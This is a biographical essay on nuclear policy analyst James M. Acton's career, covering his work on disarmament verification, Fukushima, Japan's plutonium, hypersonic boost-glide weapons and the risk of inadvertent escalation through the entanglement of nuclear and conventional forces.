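# James M. Acton: from theoretical physics to Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program

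## From physics to arms control verification in London, up to 2008

James M. Acton is a British physicist who works on nuclear weapons policy. He holds the Jessica T. Mathews Chair at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, and co-directs its Nuclear Policy Program. According to his Carnegie staff profile, *James M. Acton*, he is writing a book on how advanced nonnuclear weapons could lead to nuclear escalation. He came to that subject fairly late. When he first left physics, he worked in London on how one state can check that another has given up the weapons it promised to give up.

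Some terms recur throughout his work. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh any gain. Counterforce is the targeting of an opponent's nuclear forces and their command systems, rather than its cities or economy. Verification covers the inspections, measurements and records that states use to check that others keep an arms control commitment. Safeguards are the narrower set of accounting measures and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, applies to civil nuclear material to detect any diversion to weapons. Counterforce can make verification harder, because a state that fears an attack on its nuclear forces has good reason to hide them.

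### Cambridge, VERTIC and King's

Acton earned a PhD in theoretical physics at Cambridge University's Cavendish Laboratory, where he also worked as a research associate. His published biographies do not give his thesis title or the dates of his degree. He then became science and technology researcher at the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a London organisation that studies how to monitor treaties. In July 2006 VERTIC published a paper he wrote with Carter Newman on how the IAEA might verify military research and development, the part of a bomb programme that need not involve nuclear material.

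While at VERTIC, he took part in a dialogue between Britain and Norway on how to verify the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead. Inspectors want proof that the object entering the dismantlement plant is a real warhead and that all its fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that makes the explosion possible, ends up out of military use. But the owner cannot let them look at the warhead because its design is secret. When the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also forbids the owner to show them anything that would help them build one.

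Most research on this problem has focused on the "information barrier", a device that sits between an ordinary radiation detector and the inspectors and removes the secret part of the reading. Inspectors point the detector at a closed container and may see only a green or red light. One way to decide which light to show is attribute verification, which counts an object as a warhead if it has certain properties, such as some minimum mass of plutonium. Another is template verification, which compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead.

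*Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, a 2008 study by Acton and the Carnegie Endowment's George Perkovich, describes the weaknesses of both methods. With attributes, inspectors must take the owner's threshold on trust, because the true quantity in a warhead is secret. A green light also does not show that nobody has removed some of the material. Templates need a reference that everyone trusts, which is hard to create.

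The extent of Acton's contribution to the British-Norwegian work is hard to establish. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists him as a participant, and Jeffrey Lewis, in *About James Acton*, describes him as "involved". ISODARCO, a school on arms control, adds in its short biography *James Acton* that he was later a consultant to the Norwegian government on disarmament. None of these accounts credits him with a particular technique or result.

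Acton did the consultancy while he was a lecturer at the Centre for Science and Security Studies, part of the Department of War Studies at King's College London. He taught two master's courses there, "The Science of Security" and "Science, Security and Technology Policy". From 2007 he also wrote for Arms Control Wonk, the blog that Lewis runs. Arms Control Wonk's *James Acton* lists 88 posts up to 2010, on subjects ranging from postdoctoral vacancies to a dispute over the accounting of nuclear material in Iran.

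Iran was also the subject of a paper that Acton and Joanna Little published through VERTIC in May 2007, on using voluntary safeguards to build trust in a state's nuclear programme. Because Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, a clean report on its declared plants could hardly settle what it meant to do with them. Voluntary safeguards are meant to let a state under suspicion regain some trust by accepting checks beyond those it is already required to accept, but a state with something to hide can decline them.

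*Beyond the Dirty Bomb*, from the same year, dealt with radiological terrorism, the use of radioactive material to harm people without a nuclear explosion. The most familiar form is the dirty bomb, which scatters the material with ordinary explosives. Acton argued for rethinking the threat to include newer forms of attack. Radioactive material can also harm people who swallow or inhale it, without a bomb.

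### *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*

Acton's main work of these years was *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, written with Perkovich and published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies as an Adelphi Paper on 16 September 2008. According to BASIC's *Launch of Adelphi 396*, the British Foreign Office commissioned it in part, and Perkovich was the leading author. The study does not attribute individual chapters to either man, so both share credit for the argument.

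They asked how states could eliminate nuclear weapons safely, and spent only a few pages on whether states should do so. Their motive was partly practical, since many states without nuclear weapons were refusing tighter safeguards on their civil nuclear industries while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals, and nuclear energy seemed likely to spread. They answered the familiar objection that nobody can disinvent the bomb by noting that nobody has disinvented the gas chamber or the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer either, but societies ban such things and try to catch violators.

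Nobody can force a nuclear-armed state to disarm, so the argument starts with what such a state would need to believe before it agreed to. The United States and Russia would have to go first, since each then had more than 5,000 operational warheads, with thousands more in reserve or awaiting dismantlement, while China had fewer than 200 in all. Russia and China would also need to believe that abolition would not leave them exposed to American conventional power. Much of that power lies in sensors and precision, which states have no experience of limiting through arms control. Chinese strategists already feared a conventional attack on their nuclear missiles, a danger that became central to Acton's research on escalation years later. Missile defences made this fear worse, because a state that struck first might hope to block any remaining retaliation. The disputes over Taiwan, Kashmir and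 Palestine would also have to be settled, or at least durably calmed.

The reasoning here is somewhat circular, since a world peaceful enough to give up nuclear weapons has less need of them. To resolve this, Perkovich and Acton drew on the scholar William Walker, who describes disarmament as "co-evolutionary", meaning that each small reduction improves political relations a little, which allows the next reduction.

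The authors next considered how good verification would have to be. When American inspectors checked the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, they aimed to be sure that the Soviet Union had kept fewer than about 50 of its SS-20s. Those missiles could have carried 150 warheads, which hardly mattered while each side had thousands of others. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had argued in 1961 that the tolerable error shrinks along with the arsenals, so the last step to zero requires the most inspection. That may be right, but years of clean inspections might also build trust, and the arms control analyst Steve Fetter suggested to the authors that the need for inspection could peak at around 100 warheads. The authors added that strong enforcement could make up for some weakness in inspection.

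For the warheads that a state declares, they described a procedure on which specialists broadly agreed:

1. The state lists the place and type of every warhead, and inspectors tag and seal the containers, count them and check a random sample.
2. Inspectors follow the containers to the dismantlement plant and authenticate the contents, most likely through an information barrier.
3. Workers take the warheads apart out of the inspectors' sight, while the inspectors monitor the perimeter and gates and later sweep the building for anything left behind.
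4. The state converts the fissile material into a form that reveals nothing about the design, and the material goes under safeguards.

They judged most of this feasible and thought authentication was the most likely obstacle. But no state had ever verified the whole sequence for even one warhead, and they urged the United States and Russia to try.

Hidden warheads worried them more. A country that wants to cheat has little reason to fool a detector when it can leave some weapons off its declaration, and detectors cannot find a shielded warhead more than a few metres away. The alternative is to establish how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country ever made and compare that with what it still has. The United States had done this in the mid-1990s. Its records showed 102.3 tonnes of plutonium, but it could find only 99.5. For uranium-235 the figures were 623.5 and 620.3 tonnes. The missing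 material would be enough for around a thousand warheads, and these were probably among the best accounts that any nuclear power kept. Such gaps need not mean cheating, since Britain's audit found 0.29 tonnes more plutonium than its records showed. But a former Chinese nuclear official told one of the authors that the uncertainties in the American and Russian totals exceeded everything China had ever produced.

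Inspections on demand would be of limited help. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had the right to request them but had never done so in eleven years. Even then, inspectors would need a tip about where to look.

South Africa offers some encouragement. Between 1990 and 1993 it dismantled six bombs and an unfinished seventh, and the IAEA could not prove from the accounts that it had kept no enriched uranium. The government persuaded the inspectors by opening its sites, records and staff to them and helping to resolve each discrepancy. This is close to the Iran paper's reasoning that openness earns trust which measurement alone cannot. Perkovich and Acton acknowledged the limits of the example, since South Africa had a new political order, threatened nobody and had little to gain by cheating. They doubted that inspectors' impression that Israel was hiding nothing would be enough to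 reassure its neighbours.

Even perfect verification can only show that a state has cheated, and the authors thought earlier writers on abolition had badly neglected what happens next. The evidence will probably be ambiguous. For example, inspectors might find an undeclared enrichment plant that has not yet made any weapons-grade uranium, and the owner might claim it was an oversight, with its allies' support. The UN Security Council is the likeliest enforcer, but each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself or an ally, and India might well demand a veto of its own as a condition of disarming. A separate body without vetoes could end up contradicting the Council in the middle of a war. Automatic sanctions would avoid the vote, but governments rarely commit in advance to punishing a country that can retaliate.

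So enforcement depends on relations among the major powers, above all the United States, Russia and China. Each of the eight nuclear-armed states (North Korea, which had broken its treaty obligations, is not included) would have to believe that enforcement would work in the case it feared most. For Israel, that case is a hostile neighbour with a handful of nuclear bombs, which could destroy the country. The United States could respond to an equally small arsenal with conventional weapons.

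Some states would want insurance against cheating. In 1984 the American writer Jonathan Schell had proposed that states keep the means to rebuild weapons within weeks, a "virtual arsenal" that might deter cheats. But in a crisis, one side might start rebuilding and the other might race to match it. Michael Quinlan, the British defence official whose obituary Acton wrote for Arms Control Wonk in 2009, thought a few small real arsenals would be more stable. Perkovich and Acton expected nuclear-armed states to insist on a hedge of this kind for a time, and wanted research on which kinds other states could tolerate.

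### The replies of 2009

In February 2009 Carnegie reprinted the paper with responses by experts from thirteen countries, as *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's, wrote in the volume that with this paper the study of disarmament "reaches a new maturity". He also thought the paper neglected public opinion, which could slow disarmament as easily as speed it.

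Frank Miller, a former American defence official, objected to the whole enterprise. He argued that nuclear weapons restrain great powers from fighting one another and that disarmament does little to stop their spread. The recognised nuclear powers, he said, had been cutting their arsenals for years while North Korea built a bomb and Iran moved towards one. In their closing essay, *What's Next?*, Perkovich and Acton answered that disarmament makes the large majority of states, which want no bomb, readier to help enforce the rules against the few that do. Shaming North Korea, they said, was never the chief aim. They asked whether Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would have joined the NPT as non-nuclear states had Washington and Moscow not been making deep cuts at the time. The question is reasonable but proves little, and they conceded that Argentina and Brazil, two of their other examples,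 had acted largely for domestic reasons.

Other critics thought Perkovich and Acton were too cautious. Schell complained that so much attention to obstacles took away the goal's power, and the retired Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang wanted a convention outlawing nuclear weapons first, with the details worked out later. Perkovich and Acton pointed to Iraq, which had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s despite a global ban, while the major powers did practically nothing. Schell and Pan had also asked who would enforce a ban against the United States or Russia, and Perkovich and Acton agreed that they had paid too little attention to this question. Ernesto Zedillo, the former president of Mexico, thought abolition would stall unless the Security Council's veto changed.

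Only Patricia Lewis concentrated on verification. She observed that it had worked much better than enforcement, which the authors welcomed as support for their ranking of the two problems. They also accepted it as a correction for any readers who had concluded that the difficulties of verification made abolition impossible. They were still making this point in April 2010, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*.

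The exchange left one large gap, which concerned the reductions leading to zero more than zero itself. Many plans assumed that China would join the reductions once the United States and Russia were down to 1,000 warheads each, but Perkovich and Acton could find no evidence for this. Nor had anyone properly tested the common fear that small arsenals are more dangerous than large ones because a first strike might destroy most of them. Rough equality in the thousands had not proved destabilising after the 1970s, so it was unclear why equality in the hundreds would be. Acton, who had moved to Carnegie in October 2008, took up that question next.

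## Early work at Carnegie and the rise to co-director, 2008 to 2016

Acton's first job in Washington was mainly about civil nuclear energy. According to the Carnegie Endowment's press release of 18 November 2008, *Carnegie Appoints Leading Expert on Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, he was to find practical ways to strengthen nonproliferation (the effort to stop more states getting nuclear weapons) and promote disarmament, in particular by keeping nuclear energy programmes peaceful. The description did not include conventional weapons, which took up much of his time by 2015.

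Acton started at Carnegie as an associate, then became a senior associate and later co-director of the Nuclear Policy Program. He became co-director sometime between March 2011 and September 2015. In March 2011 George Perkovich still directed the program and had just gained a deputy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Toby Dalton joins Carnegie Nuclear Policy Program* (2011). By September 2015 the author's note in Acton's *Wagging the Plutonium Dog* (2015) listed him as co-director. His other titles do not narrow the range, since a congressional witness list from December 2015 still gives only "Senior Associate".

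His first book at Carnegie, *Deterrence During Disarmament* (2011), also an Adelphi book, returned to the gap that the 2009 debate had exposed. It examines how deep cuts would affect deterrence, the confidence of allies who rely on American protection, and stability in a crisis. These do not all depend on the number of warheads. A hundred warheads on submarines at sea may deter an attacker better than a thousand in silos that it can hit. Allies care whether Washington would fight for them, which a warhead count does not show. Crisis stability is more closely tied to numbers, because a state that fears losing a small arsenal may be tempted to fire early.

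### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut all six outside power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three reactors then running shut down automatically, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the cooling systems needed electricity. Diesel generators supplied power for about 45 minutes, until the tsunami hit. The water destroyed the pumps that carried heat to the sea, stopped eleven of the twelve diesel generators and flooded the batteries in two of the units. Over the next three days all three reactors lost their cooling and their fuel melted.

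Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, rejected the idea that this was an act of God. (Mark Hibbs was a colleague at Carnegie.) Their case begins with some heights:

| | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Largest tsunami in the original design | 3.1 |
| Ground level of the seawater intakes | 4 |
| Largest tsunami in the owner's 2002 revision | 5.7 |
| Ground level of the main buildings | 10 |
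| Estimated tsunami just before landfall, 2011 | 13.1 |
| Flood level around much of the main buildings | 14–15 |

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had taken the 3.1-metre figure from a wave that reached the Fukushima coast after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. Good international practice is to look much further back, to events that may happen once in ten thousand years. In the decade before the accident, Japanese researchers had found sediment layers suggesting that a massive tsunami struck the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. One catalogue lists twelve tsunamis of more than 10 metres in and around Japan since 1498.

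TEPCO eventually simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake in 2008. The preliminary results reportedly showed that a 9-metre wave could run up the slope to more than 15 metres. The company doubted the results and meant to check them with Japan's society of civil engineers, but apparently never did. It reported them to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. The regulator had not commissioned or reviewed any study of how far a wave might run up at the plant, and in February it had cleared the oldest reactor to run for ten more years without reassessing the tsunami risk.

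Acton and Hibbs wrote only that good forecasting practice "might" have revealed the danger, because warnings are easier to spot afterwards. They were more confident that ordinary engineering could have saved the Fukushima plant. After a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in 1999, French regulators ordered all nineteen French nuclear stations to reassess their defences. The upgrades took seven years and cost €110 million. Tokai-2, about 100 miles south of Fukushima, is a closer comparison. Its owner had built a wall around two pits of seawater pumps but had sealed the pipe openings in only one of them. The tsunami flooded the unsealed pit and disabled one diesel generator, but the sealed pit stayed dry and the other two generators kept working.

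The criticism that Japan lagged behind the rest of the world is better supported for flood protection and emergency power than for cooling. Germany did not require a second way to remove reactor heat, and in France only a reactor still under construction had one. Some European experts even thought the Fukushima units probably met American rules on surviving a loss of power.

Acton and Hibbs put little blame on the operators, who worked partly in the dark and took batteries from their own cars to power the instruments. By the time the operators could reasonably have known that cooling had failed in the first reactor, its fuel was already close to damage. Acton and Hibbs pointed to a regulator too close to both the industry and the officials who promoted nuclear power, to experts preoccupied with earthquakes, and to a widespread belief that a severe accident could not happen. They did not claim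 to know which mattered most.

### Japan's plutonium

The accident also upset Japan's plans for plutonium. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel to make new fuel, but the same material can go into bombs. Japan, the only state without nuclear weapons that reprocesses, had promised in 1991 not to separate more than its reactors could burn. By 2015 it had about 11 tonnes at home and 36 tonnes in Britain and France, and in June of that year none of its power reactors was running. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb, which would make the stock enough for nearly 6,000 bombs. Once finished, the plant at Rokkasho could separate about 8 tonnes more a year.

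In *Wagging the Plutonium Dog*, Acton argued that the pressure on Japan to reprocess came from local politics, while some foreign critics suspected that the country wanted to keep open the option of a bomb. He borrowed the idea of "entrapment" from William Walker, who had applied it to Britain's reprocessing programme. Entrapment occurs when a government makes so many promises to get a large project built that it can no longer change course.

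Aomori had good reason to insist on promises, because four government development schemes there had failed, starting with a sugar-beet company in 1959. The prefecture feared that a cancelled reprocessing plant would leave it with the country's nuclear waste. In 1995 its governor kept a ship carrying waste from France out of port for a day, until the national government repeated a pledge that Aomori would not become the permanent disposal site. In 1998 he secured an agreement that the plant's owner would take steps, including removing the used fuel, if reprocessing became extremely difficult. Almost 3,000 tonnes of used fuel now lay at Rokkasho, and sending it back would have filled most of the space left in the storage pools at Japan's reactors.

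Large protests in the summer of 2012 pushed Japan's ministers towards abandoning nuclear power, and the government's atomic energy commission had advised ending reprocessing too if that happened. Aomori's governor met five ministers privately. The chairman of Rokkasho's village council threatened to expel all the fuel and waste and accept no more. A week later the government published a draft policy that would phase out the reactors but continue reprocessing, which would have produced plutonium with no reactors left to use it. The full cabinet never approved the plan. The government lost the election that December, and its successor kept both nuclear power and reprocessing.

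Critics thought Aomori was bluffing, since moving the fuel was nearly impossible and would have cost the area a lot of money. Nuclear subsidies paid for about 19 percent of Rokkasho village's spending in 2013. Acton conceded that earlier negotiations might have found a solution, but ministers had acted as if they believed the threat. Aomori could also turn away foreign ships with little harm to itself, while Tokyo would have had to explain the breach to Britain and France. The plant's finances added to the pressure, because its owner had ¥920 billion in loans and depended on a fund that the law reserved for reprocessing.

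This explains the 2012 decision well. Acton's forecast that Japan would probably be separating more plutonium than it could burn within a decade was less certain, because it depended on Rokkasho opening, and he expected more delays. He advised Japan to run the plant below capacity, ask Britain and perhaps France to take over the plutonium they held, and find other storage for used fuel so that a later government would have a real choice. He argued that even a stockpile with innocent origins could tempt terrorists, alarm China and make it harder to persuade countries such as Iran to accept limits.

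### Conventional prompt global strike

Meanwhile, Acton was studying the kind of American conventional power that he and Perkovich had expected to hinder disarmament. Conventional prompt global strike was a plan for nonnuclear weapons that could hit a target anywhere on Earth in as little as an hour. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2016) describes them as a "niche" addition to existing forces. Congress generally liked the idea but restricted its funding.

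Acton (2013) began *Silver Bullet?* by asking what the weapons were for, which the Pentagon had not settled. His short paper for the Carnegie Endowment lists four possible missions: stopping a new nuclear state such as North Korea from using its arsenal, destroying weapons that threaten satellites, breaking through defences that keep American forces out of a region, and killing terrorist leaders. These missions differ in how fast the weapon must arrive, how far it must fly, whether surprise matters and how well the enemy protects the target. For some of them, a stealthy aircraft or a slower missile based nearby might do as well, and Acton wanted the United States to compare these options before it bought anything.

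The report also covered the intelligence, surveillance and command systems that the weapons would need, which Acton thought the Pentagon had neglected. A missile that arrives within the hour is of little use if nobody knows where the target is, or can find out afterwards whether the missile hit it. An opponent could also jam satellite navigation, move the target or bury it deeper.

Then there was the risk of escalation. The administration of George W. Bush had proposed putting conventional warheads on some Trident missiles, which submarines carry with nuclear warheads. Congress worried that Russia might see such a launch and take it for a nuclear attack. Acton calls this problem "warhead ambiguity", and he thought it had taken up too much of the debate. He was more concerned about other dangers:

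- An observing state might not know which country a manoeuvring weapon was heading for ("destination ambiguity").
- It might think its nuclear forces were under attack when the real target was conventional ("target ambiguity"), for example because both relied on the same command systems.
- A state that expected to lose its nuclear weapons might threaten to use them first, or do so.

The choice of weapon involves a trade-off between these risks. A boost-glide weapon starts on a rocket and then glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Its path differs from a ballistic missile's, which should make it harder to mistake for a nuclear-armed missile. But unlike a ballistic missile's, its landing point can't be predicted once the rocket motor burns out. Acton therefore recommended that Washington negotiate confidence-building measures with Russia and China whichever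 technology it chose, and weigh the risks against any gain in deterrence. According to Carnegie Moscow Center (2013), when he presented the report in Moscow that October, he argued neither for nor against the weapons and said that no clear strategic need was driving them.

### The physics of a glider

Much of the argument depended on what gliders could do, and Acton's training was useful here. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, an article in *Science & Global Security*, Acton (2015) built a simple model and applied it to Pentagon data on the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle-2, an American glider that flew in 2010 and 2011. A real glider may bob up and down as it enters the atmosphere, but Acton assumed that it settles directly into "equilibrium gliding", a smooth and gradual descent.

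In that state, the glider stays up partly through lift from the thin air and partly through its speed around the curved Earth, which is also what keeps a satellite in orbit. At speed v, lift must supply an upward acceleration of only g − v²/r, where g is gravitational acceleration and r is the Earth's radius. Drag equals lift divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, so the glider slows at a rate of (g − v²/r)/(L/D). The vehicle's mass and shape and the air's density do not appear in this formula, so an outsider who knows how quickly the glider lost speed can estimate L/D without seeing the design. Acton estimated it at 2.6.

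Adding up the distance covered while the speed falls from v to zero gives the range:

range = (L/D) × (r/2) × ln[1/(1 − v²/gr)]

This example uses Acton's estimate of 2.6 for L/D and a starting speed of 6 kilometres per second, a round number chosen for illustration. With r as 6,371 kilometres and g as 9.81 metres per second squared, v²/gr is about 0.576, the logarithm is about 0.858, and the range is about 7,100 kilometres. The range is very sensitive to speed, falling to about 4,200 kilometres at 5 kilometres per second and rising to about 12,700 at 7.

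The formula covers only the glide, not the distance flown on the rocket, the entry into the atmosphere or the final dive. It treats L/D as constant, although it changes with the vehicle's speed and angle, and it ignores the Earth's rotation and the range lost in turns. It also assumes the glider slows to a standstill, which no weapon would do. If the glide ends at 2 kilometres per second, the range falls to about 6,600 kilometres. By the same equations, that glide takes about 26 minutes, roughly as long as a ballistic missile needs to cover the distance, so a glider's main attraction is its path rather than its speed.

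That path also affects how much warning a defender gets, which Acton used the model to calculate. A radar at sea level cannot detect an object 40 kilometres up until the object is within about 700 kilometres, and a glider moving at 3 kilometres per second covers that distance in about four minutes. A ballistic missile climbs hundreds of kilometres higher, so it comes over the horizon much sooner.

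In the article, Acton estimated that gliders could penetrate deeper than existing nonnuclear weapons but would be worse at destroying missile silos. A warhead that scattered a cloud of particles would probably work against a mobile missile from much further away than an explosive one. He presented these calculations as approximate.

Later analysts have replaced such formulas with computer models of the whole flight, but they still rely on the tests of 2010 and 2011. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, concluded from recent technical work that many common beliefs about hypersonic weapons are exaggerated or false. This criticism applies more to popular claims than to Acton's equations, which give little support to the idea that gliders are uniquely fast. A ballistic missile with a manoeuvring warhead is an apparently cheaper alternative to a glider. It can dodge defences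 near the target, steer accurately and shift its aim by hundreds of kilometres, but it cannot fly long distances below 50 kilometres as a glider can.

### Before Congress

On 8 December 2015 Acton told a House subcommittee that he was "genuinely undecided" about whether the United States should buy the weapons. His complaint in the hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Prompt Global Strike* (2016), was much the same as in *Silver Bullet?*: the Pentagon still had no official policy on which missions the weapons were for, so nobody could judge which design was best or whether something cheaper would do. He wanted more research and flight tests before any decision to buy.

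Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, argued in favour. He said that if an urgent target had appeared far from American forces, the only prompt weapon he could have offered the president was a nuclear missile. He wanted a conventional option for a small number of such targets, but not at the expense of modernising the nuclear arsenal. He shared some of Acton's concerns about intelligence and command systems. His argument shows a gap in American capabilities, but how much it matters depends on how many such targets there are. Acton made a similar point about buried targets. He calculated that a hypersonic weapon might get through 40 metres of reinforced concrete, against about 20 for the largest existing bomb. But he did not know how many targets lay between those depths, and only people with access to classified information could find out.

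The two men also differed on how an opponent would interpret a launch. The Pentagon argued that Russia could recognise a glider by its unusual path. Acton replied that Russia might see the launch by satellite but then lose the glider, which would fly too low for early-warning radar. If the weapon was heading for Iran or North Korea, Russia might not know that it wasn't the target. (A satellite with sensitive enough infrared sensors might be able to follow the glider, because it gets very hot.) Kehler thought that such problems were manageable, since the United States had often used cruise missiles and B-2 bombers, which can also carry nuclear weapons, without anyone mistaking the attacks for nuclear ones. John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman from California, pointed out that none of those attacks had been against Russia or China. Kehler had already accepted that a war with either would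 call for more care.

Acton also testified on hypersonic weapons to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that Congress created. The Luxembourg Forum's *Acton James*, a biography written after the plutonium report, says he had won a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate foundation, to study how advanced conventional weapons could cause a war to escalate.

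## Research on how a conventional war could turn nuclear, from 2017

The grant for Acton's work on escalation came in October 2015. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Six Nuclear Security Programs Win Major Grants* (2015), nearly 50 teams applied, and six won up to $500,000 each for two years of work on how new technologies were adding to nuclear danger. The Carnegie Endowment's winning project was already titled "Escalation through Entanglement". Escalation, one of several concerns in *Silver Bullet?*, now became Acton's main subject.

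Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act intensifies a conflict in a way that whoever carried it out did not intend or expect. For example, a general might bomb a radar to protect his aircraft but lead the enemy to believe that a nuclear attack is coming. Entanglement refers to the ways nuclear and nonnuclear forces are connected. Some weapons are dual-use, meaning they serve both nuclear and nonnuclear operations. Some bases house both kinds of force, and conventional weapons can increasingly threaten nuclear ones. The two kinds of force may also share command, control, communication and intelligence (C3I) systems, which include the satellites, radars, communication links and centres used to warn and direct them.

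Scholars worried that a conventional war could turn nuclear before Acton worked on the subject. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, published *Inadvertent Escalation* in 1991, and Caitlin Talmadge asked in 2017 whether a conventional war could push China into using nuclear weapons. The Atlantic Council (2021) ranks both works and Acton's 2018 article among the most important writing on the subject.

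### Russian and Chinese views

The project's first large product was *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a book that Acton edited. It was meant to widen a debate in which nearly everyone was American and was thinking about a war with China. Acton thought the lack of Russian and Chinese opinion was a serious weakness because escalation depends so much on what each side believes. He wrote the preface and a closing chapter on policy, and three Russian and two Chinese specialists wrote the main chapters.

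The Russians, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, thought that Russian strategists underestimated the danger by assuming that any decision to use nuclear weapons would be rational. Russia keeps strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as ordinary ships and aircraft, so an attack on the ordinary ones might also destroy the strategic ones. It does this to save money and for administrative convenience. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, writing on China, called the risks real and growing but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believed. They also reported a suspicion among Chinese experts that Americans talked about escalation to hold back China's military modernisation.

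In his own chapter, Acton argued that believing inadvertent escalation is unlikely makes it more likely. Leaders who think the risk is low do less in peacetime to reduce it. In a war, they are also more likely to interpret ambiguous events in the worst way, because they assume that any damage they suffer was intended.

Acton took up the Jessica T. Mathews Chair around this time. In February 2018 his byline still gave his title as senior fellow. The earliest dated page linking him to the chair is NSI's *Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), a notice for his 19 April talk, which lists him as "Jessica Matthews senior fellow". The Carnegie Endowment was using his present title by September.

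### *Escalation Through Entanglement*

Most earlier writers had asked how American strikes might frighten Russia or China. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, an article in *International Security*, Acton (2018) also asked how Russian or Chinese strikes might frighten the United States, a possibility analysts had hardly considered since the Cold War.

Acton argues that an enemy has good reason to attack the satellites and radars that find targets, carry orders and guide missile defences, because conventional forces fight worse without them. But many of these systems also serve nuclear forces. He calls a strike "incidental" when the attacker wants only to weaken conventional operations but weakens nuclear ones as well.

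In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, a Belfer Center summary for policymakers, he gave four reasons why such strikes were becoming more likely and more effective. Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles had all improved. C3I systems had gone digital, which exposed them to hackers, and in the United States tight budgets had left fewer backups. The American system increasingly relied on dual-use equipment, and the Russian and Chinese systems almost certainly contained some. The war plans of all three countries also seemed to put growing emphasis on attacking an opponent's C3I.

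American early-warning satellites are his main example. They watch for nuclear missiles, but they also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ones. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, noted that once older systems retired, the United States would depend on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack, with a handful of ground-based radars as backup. In 2014 General William Shelton, then the head of US Space Command, had acknowledged that the loss of just one could leave gaps in the watch for launches. A war in Europe might then go like this:

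1. Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe, and American missile defences intercept many of them.
2. Russia attacks the early-warning satellites so that more of its missiles get through.
3. Washington can no longer watch reliably for nuclear launches. The same satellites help to defend American territory against a small nuclear strike, so officials conclude that Russia is preparing one.
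4. The United States threatens to use nuclear weapons, or bombs anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia after weeks of avoiding such targets.
5. Russia, which has been fighting a conventional war, now has to decide what the Americans are preparing for.

Acton calls the mistake in Washington "misinterpreted warning". But the United States might react strongly even without this mistake. American strategy includes damage limitation, reducing the harm an opponent's nuclear weapons could do by destroying them before launch or intercepting them in flight. This requires very good C3I, for example to find missiles that move on trucks. As the satellites and radars failed, leaders might fear that damage limitation would be impossible by the time the war turned nuclear, and feel pressed to act before the "damage-limitation window" closed.

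Some readers thought Acton meant that the United States could disarm Russia or China. He later added a preface saying that it could not, and that damage limitation would almost certainly fail. He argued that leaders might still be reluctant to lose the option, partly because they might not understand how poor it was. This mechanism is hard to test because it depends on how well a president understands the limits of his own forces.

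When the United States is the attacker, the more likely danger is "crisis instability", the pressure on a state to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. China or Russia might take a strike on a dual-use radar as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. It might then move its mobile missiles out of their bases for safety, which Washington could mistake for preparation to fire. In their September 2018 brief, *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao added that Russia might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles if it lost its early-warning satellites. It could then fire the missiles at very short notice if its ground radars detected an attack or stopped working.

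Acton thinks any of these paths could lead directly to nuclear use, most likely a limited strike to scare the opponent into backing down. But he considers threats and wider conventional attacks more probable, with nuclear use a risk later.

The second step of the satellite example is the weakest. Acton argued that Russia and China would have strong incentives to attack the satellites, and some Chinese experts had recommended doing so. But in the volume by Acton and colleagues, the Russian authors expected both sides to leave early-warning satellites alone in a conventional war, though they could not be certain. Zhao and Li thought Americans probably overestimated China's readiness to use anti-satellite weapons at all. If they are right, a strike on the satellites is less likely, but an American government that expects one is more likely to overreact to signs of it.

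In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the Trump administration addressed the same weakness by threatening to consider a nuclear response to nonnuclear attacks on nuclear C3I. Acton agreed about the problem but called the threat disproportionate. Destroying a satellite would almost certainly kill nobody, so Moscow or Beijing might not believe the threat, and the president would then have to back down or risk a nuclear war. He preferred to put 20 or 30 small sensors on satellites being launched for other purposes. The network would be less capable than a few sophisticated satellites but could survive many more losses. Separate systems for nuclear and conventional operations would be expensive, and it would still be unclear which one should track a missile that might carry either type of warhead.

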